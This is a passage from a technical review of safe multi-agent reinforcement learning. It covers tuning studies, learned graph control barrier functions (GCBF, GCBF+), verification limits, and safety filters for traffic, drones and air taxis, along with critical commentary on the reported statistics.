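| Early stopping | Keeps the best saved policy instead of the last one | Helped | t(161) = 6.16 |
| More exploration in MAPPO and HAPPO | Rewards varied actions during training | Helped | t(107) = 6.64 |
| Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) | Judges actions by a blend of actual rewards and the critic's predictions | Hurt | t(107) = 7.44 |
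| Parameter sharing | All agents use one network | Hurt | t(161) = 7.01 |
| PopArt | Rescales the critic's targets during training | Hurt | t(107) = 4.84 |

A paired t-test with 161 degrees of freedom has 162 pairs, which matches 18 tasks times three algorithms times three measures. If the researchers entered a team's cooperation, robustness and resilience as separate pairs, the t values overstate the evidence, because the three measures often rise and fall together.

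Early stopping picks the saved policy with the highest sum of cooperation, robustness and resilience. The researchers then judged it by those same measures, so it was bound to look good. Combined with other settings, it raised robustness by 13.6% on average, but cooperation and resilience by less than 3%. The practical advice is to test saved policies under disturbances before choosing one, much as Ahmed does.

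The advice against GAE, PopArt and parameter sharing surprised Li and colleagues, since all three are standard in MAPPO. They therefore checked MAPPO's normal reward on other widely used tasks, including these four:

| Task | Standard settings | Without GAE | Without PopArt | Without sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, 3 Marines | 18.6 | 18.8 | 18.8 | 11.6 |
| StarCraft, 2 Stalkers and 3 Zealots | 28.7 | 28.1 | 28.8 | 25.2 |
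| Simulated ant, 4 agents | 12,256 | 8,253 | 8,716 | 17,261 |
| Simulated cheetah, 6 agents | 19,273 | 6,629 | 8,876 | 28,280 |

Sharing one network among agents helped the StarCraft teams but hurt the simulated animals, in which each agent controls different joints. GAE and PopArt were valuable for the animals but made almost no difference in StarCraft. Li and colleagues suggest that GAE works best when rewards are frequent and predictable, because the critic's predictions are then more accurate.

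Settings can also interact. In Li and colleagues' analysis of the best combinations for each task, parameter sharing helped teams of similar agents, such as those in the traffic tasks, and a faster critic remained useful. But switching off GAE and using Leaky ReLU, which had each helped on their own, had slightly negative effects. The table is therefore better used as a list of settings to try first than as a set to adopt all at once.

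### How much tuning achieved

The best settings for each task improved cooperation by an average of 52.6%, robustness by 34.8% and resilience by 60.3%. Each percentage is the tuned team's gain over a team trained with default settings, divided by the default team's gain over an untrained team. If an untrained team scores 0, the default team 100 and the tuned team 150, the improvement is 50%. This scale can exaggerate improvements on tasks where the default team learned little. If the default team scores only 10, an increase to 20 counts as 100%. Li and colleagues limited the most extreme values to reduce this effect.

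They also chose the settings using the same measures on which they report the gains, so luck probably accounts for some of the improvement. For example, if 34 configurations were equally good and each measured score had a random error of about 10%, the best would appear about 21% better than average. Measuring the gains on separate tests, not used to choose the settings, would have given a cleaner estimate.

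The check on ERNIE is more independent because it applies the settings to a different training method, although the tasks are the same. Li and colleagues trained ERNIE with the settings they had selected for the ordinary algorithms. Compared with ERNIE under default settings, cooperation rose by 89.4%, robustness by 65.8% and resilience by 83.0%. The check does not compare tuned ERNIE with a tuned ordinary algorithm, so it does not show how much ERNIE's own penalty adds when both have good settings.

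If tuning alone can improve robustness this much, a new method in any comparison between robust and ordinary training can appear better only because its designers tuned it more carefully than its rivals. RMA3C's lead over MAPPO, for example, might shrink or grow if both used the best settings for the task.

All three algorithms in the study are policy-gradient methods, which suit the continuous actions that most of the tasks require. The study did not test QMIX, the target of many of the StarCraft attacks, so the recommended settings may not help teams trained with QMIX.

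All 27 evaluations also measure return rather than safety, so a higher robustness score need not mean fewer collisions. In the test with extra obstacles, the drones reached their goal after minor collisions, and Li and colleagues still took this as a sign of robustness.

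## Tests of barrier functions learned by neural networks

The braking-distance barrier exists because a short formula gives a robot's stopping distance on a line. No formula as short exists for a drone that must tilt before changing direction. Garg and colleagues found no general method that produces a barrier function for any multi-agent system. Engineers can write barriers by hand for simple dynamics. If the equations of motion are polynomials, they can compute a barrier by convex optimisation, but the amount of computation grows exponentially with the polynomials' degree. Researchers have therefore trained neural networks to serve as barriers.

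### How a network learns a barrier

Training uses a simulator and a nominal controller that steers each agent to its goal without regard to collisions. One network outputs the barrier value h, and another outputs the agent's action u. The procedure repeats four steps:

1. Run the agents in the simulator under the current controller and record the states they reach.
2. Label states as unsafe if agents are too close together, and as safe if they are well apart.
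3. Estimate ḣ by dividing the change in h over one time step by the length of the step.
4. Adjust both networks to reduce a loss.

Apart from small differences, the loss is

L = Σ max(0, γ − h) + Σ max(0, γ + h) + Σ max(0, γ − ḣ − αh) + η Σ ‖u − û‖

The sums run over safe states, unsafe states, states where the barrier condition should hold, and all states. The constant α sets how fast h may fall, γ is a small margin, and û is the nominal action. With γ = 0.02, an unsafe state where the network outputs h = 0.3 adds 0.32 to the loss. If α = 1, h = 0.5, and h is falling by 0.6 per second, the third term adds 0.12. Training can remove this penalty by making the agents brake harder or by changing h.

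The rate ḣ for one agent also depends on its neighbours' actions, so training adjusts their controllers too. As a result, the agents learn compatible ways of avoiding each other. Once trained, an agent needs only its own observations to act.

### From eight agents to 1,024

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2021) were the first to train barriers and controllers together for teams, in *Learning Safe Multi-Agent Control with Decentralized Neural Barrier Certificates*. An agent's number of neighbours changes as it moves, but an ordinary network needs an input of fixed length. Their network encodes each neighbour as a list of numbers, then keeps only the largest value in each position across all the lists. The result has the same length however many neighbours there are, and it doesn't depend on their order.

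The networks were trained with eight agents, then copied to as many as 1,024 agents. An additional step, online refinement, checks the barrier condition while the agents run and adjusts any action that violates it. The table shows safety rates for simulated drones.

| Setting | Agents | With refinement | Without refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 32 | 99.87% | 98.69% |
| Maze | 1,024 | 99.56% | 97.41% |
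| Tunnel | 32 | 99.88% | 98.66% |
| Tunnel | 1,024 | 99.46% | 97.27% |

These rates make the agents look safer than they are, because they measure the share of time that an average agent spends at a safe distance. At 99.56%, four or five of the 1,024 drones are, on average, too close to another at any moment. Many more could collide briefly over a whole run. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee complete safety, mainly because the barrier conditions can fail in states that training did not cover.

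With 32 agents, their method was still much safer than MADDPG and other learning methods, even though MADDPG had about 1,000 times as much training data. A run of their method with 32 drones took about 200 seconds, whereas they estimate that an earlier method with a hand-made barrier would have taken more than 70 hours.

### Barriers on graphs

Zhang, Garg and Fan (2023), in *Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions Guided Distributed Collision-avoidance Multi-agent Control*, replaced this encoding with a graph neural network in a method called GCBF (graph control barrier function). The graph's nodes are the agents and the points where beams from their laser scanners (LiDAR) hit obstacles. Edges connect each agent to every node within its sensing radius and carry data such as relative position and velocity. One small network encodes each edge, another assigns it a weight, and a third computes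 h from the weighted sum of the encodings. All agents and edges share these networks, so the networks do not depend on the size of the team.

The weights, known as attention, also solve a problem with estimating ḣ. If a neighbour leaves sensing range between two time steps, h could jump even though the danger has hardly changed. In training, the network learns to give distant neighbours weights near zero, so their departure barely changes h.

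GCBF was trained with 16 agents and tested with up to 1,024 simulated cars and 4,096 simulated drones. The success rate is the share of agents that reach their goals without colliding, a stricter measure than Qin and colleagues' safety rate. With more than 1,000 agents, GCBF kept success rates above 50%, while MAPPO and the method of Qin and colleagues failed almost completely in the harder settings.

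As the number of agents increased, the success rate never fell below 97.1% when the researchers enlarged the space to keep the density constant and limited each agent's journey to 4 units. The number of agents was therefore not the main difficulty. Longer journeys and denser crowds lead to more encounters between agents, which give them more chances to fail.

They also tested hand-made barriers on cars with simple dynamics. A central quadratic program prevented all collisions, but with 128 cars it took 0.244 seconds per step, too slow for cars that needed a new action every 0.03 seconds. When each car solved its own program, the share of cars that avoided collisions fell from 94.5% with 16 cars to 55% with 128. However, each car assumed that its neighbours would follow their nominal actions without trying to avoid it. The constraint-sharing rule of Wang and colleagues avoids that assumption,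 so this test used a weak version of the hand-made approach.

### Better labels and a better target

The first GCBF labelled a state safe if the agents were far enough apart, however fast they were moving. Two robots that could no longer stop in time to avoid colliding would still be labelled safe. No valid barrier function can be positive in such a state, so a network that fits these labels cannot be a valid barrier function.

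In *GCBF+*, Zhang, So and colleagues (2024) instead run the current controller forward for T steps. They label a state safe if no collision follows and unsafe if the agents are already colliding, and leave all other states unlabelled. For most types of robot they used T = 32, about one second in the car simulations. In one test, T = 4 noticeably lowered the safety rate. With T = 64, no agent collided, but 2% failed to reach their goals in time.

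GCBF+ also changes the last term of the loss. In earlier methods, this term pulled the controller towards the nominal action even when that action led to a collision, so safety conflicted with progress. GCBF+ instead trains the controller to imitate a barrier filter that uses the current h to correct the whole team's actions together. The trained controller replaces the filter in the deployed system, so no quadratic program runs there and nothing checks the network's actions.

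Zhang, So and colleagues prove that a single valid graph barrier keeps a team of any size safe. Only a limited number of agents fit inside a sensing radius without colliding, so a barrier that is valid for every neighbourhood up to that size also covers every neighbourhood in a larger team. The proof also requires a neighbour's influence on the barrier value h to be exactly zero at the sensing radius. The attention weights come close to zero there, but their formula never gives exactly zero.

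Training covers far fewer neighbourhoods than the theorem requires. It uses eight agents, so no agent has more than seven others nearby. In the densest two-dimensional test, 1,024 agents share a square 8 units wide and sense everything within 0.5 units. If they are spread uniformly at random, an agent has about 12 others in range on average. The networks therefore have to extrapolate, and the theorem does not establish how well they do so.

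### What GCBF+ achieved in simulation

The tests covered five types of robot, with 96 runs per setting. GCBF+ kept more than 80% of agents free of collisions in teams of over 1,000, although at 80%, about 205 of 1,024 agents would still collide. Its advantage was largest for robots with complex dynamics. On simulated Crazyflies, which are small four-rotor drones, its success rate was 45 percentage points higher than that of InforMARL, a relative of MAPPO that uses a graph network. It was 65 points higher than that of the original GCBF, which ran without its online refinement.

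Agent density explains much of the difference between the results in the two GCBF papers. The 2023 paper reports a success rate of 98.9% for 128 simulated Crazyflies, whereas the later one reports less than 10% for the same method on robots with complex dynamics. The later paper's three-dimensional space was 4 units wide, compared with 16 in the earlier density tests, so the same number of agents would be 64 times as dense.

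The same caution applies to the best result for GCBF+, a success rate above 98% with 1,024 agents and 128 obstacles. In two dimensions, those agents moved in a square 32 units wide, which has 16 times the area used in the densest test without obstacles. The robots in the obstacle tests also had simple, linear dynamics.

Hand-made barriers did worse for two reasons. With a small α, agents that divided each pair constraint equally were about as safe as those with GCBF+, but many never reached their goals. With a larger α, they braked late and needed more braking than their motors could deliver. The barriers in these tests ignored acceleration limits because Zhang, So and colleagues know of no systematic way to include them for teams. The braking-distance barrier does include these limits for robots with simple dynamics, so a hand-made barrier should do better on such robots than these results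 suggest.

GCBF+ also reached fewer goals as crowds became denser, while InforMARL reached nearly all of them but had many more collisions. GCBF+ relies on the nominal controller for progress, which cannot resolve a deadlock. *Generalizable Multi-Agent Planning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications via Diffusion* (2026), which uses GCBF+ to steer its agents, leaves obstacles out of its tests of team size for this reason. *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2026) takes another approach, learning a certificate for progress as well as safety.

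### Real drones and imperfect inputs

Zhang, So and colleagues also flew real Crazyflie drones. Six drones swapped places across a circle in 32 trials without a collision, and eight further trials with large fixed obstacles also succeeded. Other flights included a swap by eight drones, a test with an obstacle that a person moved around, and landings on moving ground robots. If the 32 swap trials are typical, they are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 9% at 95% confidence.

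These flights are the main evidence on how learned team barriers perform with imperfect inputs. A laptop computed the actions from an indoor tracking system's estimates of position and velocity, so the barrier never received the exact state. But the researchers did not vary the size of the errors, and good indoor tracking keeps them small. The drones also carried no laser scanners, so the program used each drone's estimated position to calculate what a scanner would have detected. The tests therefore left out the faults of a real sensor.

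In the simulations, agents received exact data about everything in range. Zhang, Garg and Fan list this as a limitation, because a robot can measure a neighbour's relative position but cannot accurately estimate its velocity. They tested the effect of missing information by shortening the sensing radius after training. Reducing it from 1 unit to 0.5 made no difference, but much smaller values lowered the success rate because agents had less time to react. An agent with a short range still knows the true position of everything it can detect, so the test provides little evidence about how agents handle false positions.

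False states could also disrupt coordination between agents. A GCBF+ agent can ignore its neighbours' chosen actions because it was trained on the assumption that they all run the same controller. If one neighbour receives a false state, it may take an action that the others did not learn to allow for. Rober and colleagues trained their neural filter with estimation errors, but only for a single robot.

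### Barriers joined to learned policies

GCBF and GCBF+ start from a nominal policy, a simple controller that heads for a goal. Many cooperative tasks have no such controller, so *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Safe Optimal Control* (2025) presents a method that learns a graph barrier and a task policy together. The method works in discrete time, where the value of h at the next step can depend nonlinearly on the action, so a quadratic program may not find the closest safe action. A valid barrier is also harder to find than in continuous time, even if the controls have no limits.

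In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Through Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) train a team with MAPPO, freeze its policy, and then train a graph network to correct the policy's actions. The network learns from the corrections that a quadratic program would make, and they scale its output and add it to the policy's action. In the test, agents had to spread out over a set of landmarks without colliding or leaving the area.

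| Method | Return | Violation rate | Landmarks covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | −900 | 31.2% | 84.8% |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | −960 | 8.4% | 80.9% |
| MACPO | −1,019 | 2.3% | 72.7% |
| MAPPO with graph barrier | −938 | 3.3% | 82.9% |

The barrier removed about nine tenths of MAPPO's violations with little loss in task performance. MACPO had slightly fewer violations, but the difference is smaller than the spread in either figure, and MACPO covered far fewer landmarks. Deng and colleagues describe their method as achieving zero violations, but their own result is 3.3%. They argue that minimising the penalty on the barrier condition keeps the system safe indefinitely. That would follow only if the penalty were zero in every state the team can reach, and nothing checks the corrected action before an agent carries it out. Their definition of the violation rate, one minus the share of landmarks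 covered, also does not match the table, so it is unclear what the 3.3% measures.

*Capability-Conditioned Graph Control Barrier Functions for Zero-Shot Safe Navigation* (2026) gives the barrier function a description of the velocities each robot can achieve, so that one function can serve a team of robots with different capabilities. As in GCBF+, the policy imitates actions supplied by a quadratic program based on the learned barrier function. *Deep Equivariant Multi-Agent Control Barrier Functions* (2025) builds symmetry into the network. For example, rotating a scene rotates the actions with it, so the network need not learn each orientation separately.

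### From a low loss to a proof

A loss of zero means that the conditions hold at the sampled states, but the safety theorem requires them to hold everywhere in the region it covers. The margin γ is one way to cover the states between samples. Suppose the left side of the barrier condition can change by no more than the largest change in any coordinate. If a sample meets the condition with a margin of 0.02, then the condition also holds at every state within 0.02 of that sample in each coordinate.

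If each coordinate has a range of 1, this takes 25 samples per coordinate. Two robots in a plane have four relative coordinates, two for position and two for velocity, so about 390,000 samples would be enough. An agent with seven neighbours has 28 relative coordinates and would need about 10³⁹ samples.

Qin and colleagues prove a weaker, statistical guarantee. If training satisfies all the conditions with a margin, then with high probability a new trajectory rarely violates them, and the bound tightens with more training trajectories. The guarantee requires new trajectories to come from the same distribution as the training ones, which Qin and colleagues approximate by collecting new data whenever the controller changes. A larger crowd, a different building or an attacker would change the distribution again. Even with a small error rate per agent, a violation becomes likely in a large swarm.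 If each of 1,024 agents independently had a 0.1% chance of a violation per run, the chance of at least one violation in a run would be 64%.

Formal verification aims to prove the conditions for whole regions. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) uses linear functions to bound a network's output over a region from above and below. If the lower bound satisfies the barrier condition, the condition holds at every point in the region. If the bounds are too loose to decide, a verifier can split the region and try again, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of coordinates.

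Garg and colleagues wrote in 2023 that verification was generally intractable for networks with more than a few hundred neurons, and that nobody had yet applied it to multi-agent systems. The GCBF+ barrier has about 1,800 neurons in its hidden layers, and the original GCBF has about 9,000. The GCBF and GCBF+ papers both say it is difficult, if not impossible, to verify that their methods always keep the system safe.

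Neural barriers can be verified for much larger systems if the systems are monotone, meaning that raising any part of the state or input never lowers any part of the next state. In a simple traffic model, for instance, adding cars to one road never reduces the number of cars on any road later. The unsafe set must also be defined so that adding cars to an unsafe state never makes it safe. Using a method that relies on these properties, Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, verified neural barriers for a network of oscillators with 13,659 state variables and a traffic network with 1,000.

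With this structure, the worst state in a box is the corner with the most cars, so checking that corner covers the whole box. Alavi and colleagues prove that a monotone system with such an unsafe set is safe exactly when a monotone barrier exists, so requiring the network to be monotone does not rule out a barrier for any such system that is safe. Under mild assumptions about how the boxes divide the space, the number of simulator queries grows in proportion to the number of state variables. When the algorithm finishes successfully, the barrier is formally valid, not just correct on samples.

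Collision avoidance does not fit this structure easily. If three robots are in a corridor and the middle one moves right, it gets closer to one neighbour and further from the other, so neither direction is always more dangerous. Alavi and colleagues point out that one can embed any system in a larger monotone system, but their benchmarks are traffic, power, oscillator and biological models, not robots that must avoid one another.

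## Side-by-side tests of safety layers when the state is known

Collision rates from different studies are hard to compare because the studies use different robots, crowds and definitions of a collision. Xu and colleagues avoided most of this problem by running eleven safety filters on the same unsafe driving policies in the same simulated traffic. Their own filter, which uses what they call a backup-horizon barrier, performed best. All eleven filters received the exact state of every vehicle.

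### A barrier that looks ahead to a standstill

The backup-horizon filter predicts how the vehicles would move if they all braked as hard as possible to a stop while steering along the middle of their lanes. For each pair of vehicles, it computes the predicted gap at every tenth of a second and subtracts a required clearance of 10 cm. The smallest result is the pair's backup value, B. The filter computes a similar value for each vehicle and each edge of its lane, with a clearance of 2 cm. If no vehicle is too close to anything now and every B is at least zero, the whole team can still stop safely.

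The barrier condition limits how much B may fall in one step:

B(xₖ₊₁) ≥ (1 − λ)B(xₖ)

Here xₖ is the joint state of all vehicles at step k, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1, which Xu and colleagues set to 0.5 after tuning.

Suppose a car is approaching a stopped vehicle at 50 km/h and needs about 16 m to stop. When the gap is 30 m, B is about 14 m. If the car keeps its speed for another step, it moves 1.4 m and B falls to 12.6 m, well above the required 7 m. The filter first slows the car when B is about 2.8 m, while it can still stop. A one-step filter with the same λ would not slow the car until the gap itself was about 2.8 m.

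The backup-horizon filter has recursive feasibility because braking always satisfies its condition. If all vehicles brake now, the prediction at the next step is the remainder of the current one, so the smallest predicted gap cannot shrink. Braking satisfies every constraint at once, so the constraints cannot conflict. In the earlier corridor example, where two robots approached a third at 3.5 m/s, B would be negative because neither could stop in time. A team that starts with every B at zero or above never reaches such a state.

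Some earlier filters also predict a braking manoeuvre, but over a fixed period, and they need a separately computed set of safe final states. The backup-horizon prediction runs until every vehicle has stopped, and stationary vehicles with enough clearance stay safe. For a car at 50 km/h that can brake at 6 m/s², the prediction covers 26 steps, or 2.6 seconds.

Xu and colleagues measure the gaps between rectangles that match the vehicles' outlines. Many filters use circles instead, but a single circle around a car 4.6 m long and 2 m wide has a diameter of 5 m, so two cars passing in neighbouring lanes could appear to overlap.

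### Filtering alone after one broadcast

At each step, every vehicle broadcasts its state and route. Both vehicles in a pair can then compute both braking predictions, so they agree on the predicted gap at each future moment and the direction in which to measure it. They also agree on the budget, the amount of the gap they may use up, which is the gap minus both the 10 cm clearance and (1 − λ)B. Each vehicle receives a share of this budget, which limits how much closer its action may bring it to the other vehicle than its predicted braking would.

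For example, suppose one car's centre is 10 m behind another's, and the braking predictions bring the cars to within 2.1 m of each other. B is then 2 m, and the budget at that moment is 1 m. The study's formula gives 76 cm to the rear car, which is approaching, and 24 cm to the front car. Even if both use their full shares, 1.1 m remains between them.

Neither car needs to know the other's chosen action. Both measure their movement in the same fixed direction, so this method avoids the error that an equal split of the pair condition introduces over a finite time step. However, it rejects some safe combinations in which one car uses more than its share and the other uses less.

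The exact optimisation problem is hard to solve, so the filter solves an approximate quadratic program and checks the result against the exact conditions. If the result still fails after up to three corrections, the vehicle takes the first step of its predicted braking manoeuvre, which always passes. Xu and colleagues count each such step as a fallback.

The average computing time per step rose only from 3.3 to 8.0 ms as the number of vehicles increased from 2 to 50. A central version of the filter exceeded the available 100 ms with 20 or more vehicles. These times are based on each vehicle having its own processor and exclude the time needed to send messages.

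### Eleven filters on ten unsafe policies

Xu and colleagues compared the filters on ten MAPPO policies taken from an early stage of training, when they drove fast and collided often. The policies controlled 16 vehicles on a roundabout or 12 at an intersection, both mapped from real roads in Aachen. Each policy drove for one simulated minute per run, with three runs on its training map and three on the other, for a total of 60 runs per filter.

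In the table, a run "loses the guarantee" if B is negative at any step. An agent-step is one vehicle driving for one time step, and throughput is the number of vehicles that reach their exits per second.

| Filter | Collisions per km | Runs that lose the guarantee | Fallbacks per 1000 agent-steps | Throughput |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 60 | – | 0.87 |
| One-step, lane limits measured from the centre line | 1.22 | 60 | – | 0.75 |
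| One-step, exact shapes | 0.61 | 60 | – | 0.91 |
| One-step, discs for vehicles | 0.47 | 60 | – | 1.04 |
| One-step, smoothed distance between polygons | 0.38 | 60 | – | 0.91 |
| One-step, distance found by optimisation | 0.25 | 60 | – | 1.12 |
| Braking prediction with a fixed horizon | 0 | 14 | 3.3 | 1.19 |
| Backup horizon, equal split | 0 | 4 | 4.7 | 1.21 |
| Model predictive shielding | 0 | 0 | 65.7 | 1.18 |
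| Backup horizon, central computer | 0 | 0 | 7.4 | 1.21 |
| Backup horizon, rounded vehicle shapes | 0 | 0 | 6.9 | 1.20 |
| Backup horizon, full method | 0 | 0 | 3.3 | 1.20 |

Every collision under a one-step filter followed a step in which the filter's quadratic program had no solution. These filters needed slack in 18% to 59% of steps.

Looking ahead mattered more than modelling the vehicles' shapes exactly. The one-step filter with exact shapes still had collisions, while the backup-horizon filter with rounded shapes had none. However, the rounded shapes doubled the number of fallbacks.

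Model predictive shielding checks whether all vehicles could still brake safely after the nominal action. If they could, the vehicle takes that action; if not, it brakes fully for that step. With λ = 1, the backup-horizon filter makes the same check, but if the nominal action fails, it looks for the closest action that passes. In the tests, shielding was just as safe as the filter, and its throughput was only 2% lower. But a shielded vehicle fell back to braking about once every 1.5 seconds, compared with once every 30 seconds under the filter, so its passengers would have a much rougher ride.

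The lost guarantees are weaker evidence against the other filters than the collisions are, because Xu and colleagues judged every filter by their own backup value, B, which only some of the filters are designed to keep above zero. The fixed-horizon and equal-split filters had no collisions, even in the runs where B became negative (as low as −1.21 m).

It was also expected that the full method would have no collisions. The simulator moves the vehicles by the same equations that the filter uses for its predictions, so the test satisfies the assumptions of the proof. A collision would have indicated an error in the program or the proof. The test is therefore better evidence about efficiency and the weaknesses of the other filters than about the safety of the new filter on real roads. The proof covers only the moments when the controller acts, and a car at 50 km/h moves 1.4 m between them.

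The disc version is based on the barrier certificates of Wang and colleagues, but the one-step condition in this study compares only distances, so it appears to leave out the braking-distance term that made the original barrier valid for two robots. The rate of 0.47 collisions per km is therefore probably not a fair measure of the original method.

### Rewards based on a barrier

A filter corrects unsafe actions, but the policy may keep proposing them. In *Beyond Safety Filtering* (2026), Xu and Alrifaee use a barrier condition during training instead. They write the condition as ψ ≥ 0, compute ψ for the actions the policies propose, and add a penalty if it is negative:

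−min(1, max(0, −ψ/c))

The penalty reaches its maximum when the violation reaches the constant c. With c = 0.2, the penalty for a violation of 0.05 is 0.25 points. The agents need no quadratic program during training or afterwards.

The test simulated an intersection with small model cars. Each arrival added one point and each collision subtracted one, with a further deduction for rough driving. Averaged over all settings tested, policies trained with the barrier reward scored 7.2 points per minute, compared with −2.3 for those trained with a penalty based on time to collision and −2.8 for those trained with a penalty based on distance. With the best setting for each reward, the scores were 8.5, 7.7 and 4.5, respectively. The barrier reward's main advantage over the time-to-collision reward was therefore that it needed less tuning.

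In the later traffic study, Xu and colleagues trained ten policies with each of three rewards and tested them without a filter. The first reward was based on time-to-collision, the second was a one-step barrier reward, and the third penalised actions that violate the backup-horizon condition. The one-step barrier reward brought no clear gain in safety over the time-to-collision reward.

| Training reward | Collisions per km, training map | Collisions per km, other map |
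|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 0.86 | 1.27 |
| One-step barrier | 0.71 | 1.61 |
| Backup-horizon barrier | 0.05 | 0.59 |

The one-step reward penalises an action only when a violation is imminent, by which time the vehicle may be unable to stop. The backup-horizon reward penalises any action after which the vehicles can no longer brake safely. Policies given this reward also drove more slowly in training, at 38–40% of the speed limit compared with 47–51% for the others. The lower speed may account for some of the improvement, although about as many vehicles reached their exits. On the other map, even these policies collided about once every 1.7 km, so they still needed a filter.

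### Training with the filter switched on

Training on a new map normally means learning from collisions, which would be unacceptable with real cars. Xu and colleagues therefore trained the ten unsafe policies further with the filter switched on, on both their original map and the other one. They also penalised each policy in proportion to how much the filter changed its actions. Without this penalty, a policy could learn to rely on the filter, and it would learn little when the filter turns many different proposed actions into the same one.

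None of the 20 training runs had a collision. When the researchers then switched the filter off, the policies collided 0.04 times per km, compared with 0.89 before this training. Policies that had trained for equally long with the time-to-collision reward and no filter reached only 0.59, after 2.29 collisions per km during the training itself. (The starting figure is lower than the 1.39 in the filter comparison, although the policies are the same. These tests lasted eight minutes rather than one, so collisions caused by awkward starting positions may have counted for less.)

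Throughput without the filter rose from 0.86 to 1.02 vehicles per second, so the policies did not become safer by standing still. With the filter on again, it changed 6.1% of their actions instead of 13.7%.

Policies trained with model predictive shielding also ended at 0.04 collisions per km, so this benefit is not specific to the backup-horizon barrier. That is still one collision every 25 km, far too many to justify removing the filter.

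### The same roundabout with human drivers

In the last stage, Xu and colleagues replaced each of the 1264 human-driven vehicles in the roundabout recordings with a simulated vehicle that had the same starting state and route. With the filter on, the trained policies cut the median travel time from 12.0 to 10.3 seconds and had no collisions over the 115 km.

They saved about 90% of this time before joining the ring. Only 2.0% of the simulated vehicles stopped before entering, compared with 13.8% of the human drivers. People were as likely as not to enter ahead of a circulating car when it was 3.9 seconds away, compared with 1.4 seconds for the policies.

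Some of this gain comes from ignoring the right of way. The filter allows any safe entry, even if a car already on the roundabout must brake for it. In one case, a circulating car slowed from 8.8 m/s to about 3 m/s to let another in. This works only because the circulating car runs the same filter. The test included no human drivers, who might not brake in time. Xu and colleagues also excluded periods with pedestrians or cyclists, so the result applies only to traffic made up entirely of cooperating cars and vans.

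The ride was also rougher than with the human drivers. Median jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, was about four times as high (3.66 m/s³ compared with 0.94), because neither the reward nor the filter penalises it.

### Leaky corners

*Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (Choi, Aloor and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that also works for air taxis with a minimum speed of 60 knots, which cannot brake to a standstill because they must keep moving to stay in the air.

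The method starts with two aircraft and computes the largest separation the pair can maintain if both do their best to avoid each other. Subtracting the required separation gives a barrier that accounts for limits on speed, turning and acceleration. For air taxis, five numbers describe the pair's state, and the calculation took less than an hour on one graphics processor.

A third aircraft would add four more numbers. With 50 grid points per number, for example, the grid would grow from about 300 million points to about 2 × 10¹⁵. Choi and colleagues therefore use only the pair barriers, which leaves "leaky corners", states like the one in the corridor, where every pair is safe but the group is not. In one of their simulations, three air taxis started in such a state and came too close together although all three tried to avoid it.

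To keep agents out of leaky corners, Choi and colleagues define a conflict range, the distance beyond which an agent can stay safe whatever its neighbour does. For the small drones in their tests, the required separation is 0.5 m and the conflict range is 1 m. They prove that an agent's constraints do not conflict if every pair is safe and at most one neighbour is within its conflict range. That neighbour can cooperate with the agent, while the others can stay clear on their own. But the proof considers only one agent at a time, so it does not rule out conflicts among that agent's neighbours.

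The method has three layers:

1. The learned policy receives a penalty in training when more than one neighbour is within the conflict range, for each of them that is getting closer.
2. A selection step finds the neighbour with the lowest barrier value.
3. A filter corrects the agent's action to avoid that neighbour.

The filter avoids conflicts between constraints by enforcing only the most urgent one. In the corridor with two approaching robots, it would make the middle robot back away from one and towards the other. The method therefore depends on the policy to keep such situations rare.

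Choi and colleagues start training without a filter. Halfway through, they switch it on and gradually increase the required separation, so that early caution does not stop the agents from learning the task.

In a simulation of the layered method with eight drones, all of them reached their goals and none came too close to another. Two other methods violated the required separation in about 9% of the recorded data. These were the discrete graph barrier method described earlier, which learns without a model of the drones, and a hand-designed barrier that ignores limits on acceleration. The layered method had an accurate model and accounted for those limits, so the test does not show how much the layers themselves contributed.

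The air taxi simulations isolate the effect of training. They are based on estimates of peak demand around San Francisco, with 25 runs for each table entry. A near miss is when two aircraft are closer than the required separation.

| Training | Eight aircraft merging: travel time | Near misses | Sixteen on crossing routes: travel time | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter or penalty | 676 s | 0.055% | 987 s | 0.058% |
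| Filter only | 618 s | 0.042% | 781 s | 0.129% |
| Filter and conflict penalty | 451 s | 0.021% | 661 s | 0.056% |

The full method cut travel time by about a third in both scenarios. It also reduced near misses in the merging scenario, but barely changed their number on the crossing routes. Training with the filter alone more than doubled near misses on the crossing routes, perhaps because the policy learned to rely on a filter that handles only one neighbour.

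Choi and colleagues also tried penalising the filter's corrections, as Xu and colleagues did. In a test with six drones, this penalty reduced the share of crowded moments to 6.9%, from 15.1% with the conflict penalty. But the drones reached only 1.74 of their three waypoints on average, instead of 2.42. In the traffic study, a similar penalty made the policies safer and more efficient, so the effect seems to depend on the task or on the penalty's weight.

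### Barriers inside the policy

*HMARL-CBF* (Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues, 2025) builds the barrier into the policy instead of adding a filter afterwards. A high-level policy chooses one of five driving skills for each car: cruise, speed up, slow down, or change lane to the left or right. A quadratic program then computes the steering and acceleration that carry out the skill within the barrier constraints.

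The program also includes a soft constraint that pulls the car towards the skill's target speed or heading, which it relaxes if the constraint conflicts with safety. A neural network learns by trial and error to set the program's parameters, such as the strictness of the barriers and the size of the safety zones around other cars. Each skill ends when the car reaches its target or runs out of time.

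The tests used five road layouts in the simulator MetaDrive, with 15 to 40 cars. The table shows how many cars reached their destinations.

| Layout | Best method without barriers | HMARL-CBF | HMARL-CBF with random skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | 48% | 99% | 94% |
| Intersection | 73% | 97% | 86% |
| Roundabout | 85% | 99% | 68% |
| Bottleneck | 75% | 99% | 65% |
| Tollgate | 11% | 99% | 91% |

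The first two columns of results show a large benefit from combining skills with barriers, but none of the competing methods had a safety layer. The last column shows that the choice of skills matters too. In the roundabout and bottleneck scenarios, about a third of the cars with random skills fail to arrive, even though the barrier constraints stay in place. The success rates do not distinguish crashed cars from stuck ones, so it is unclear how often the barriers failed.

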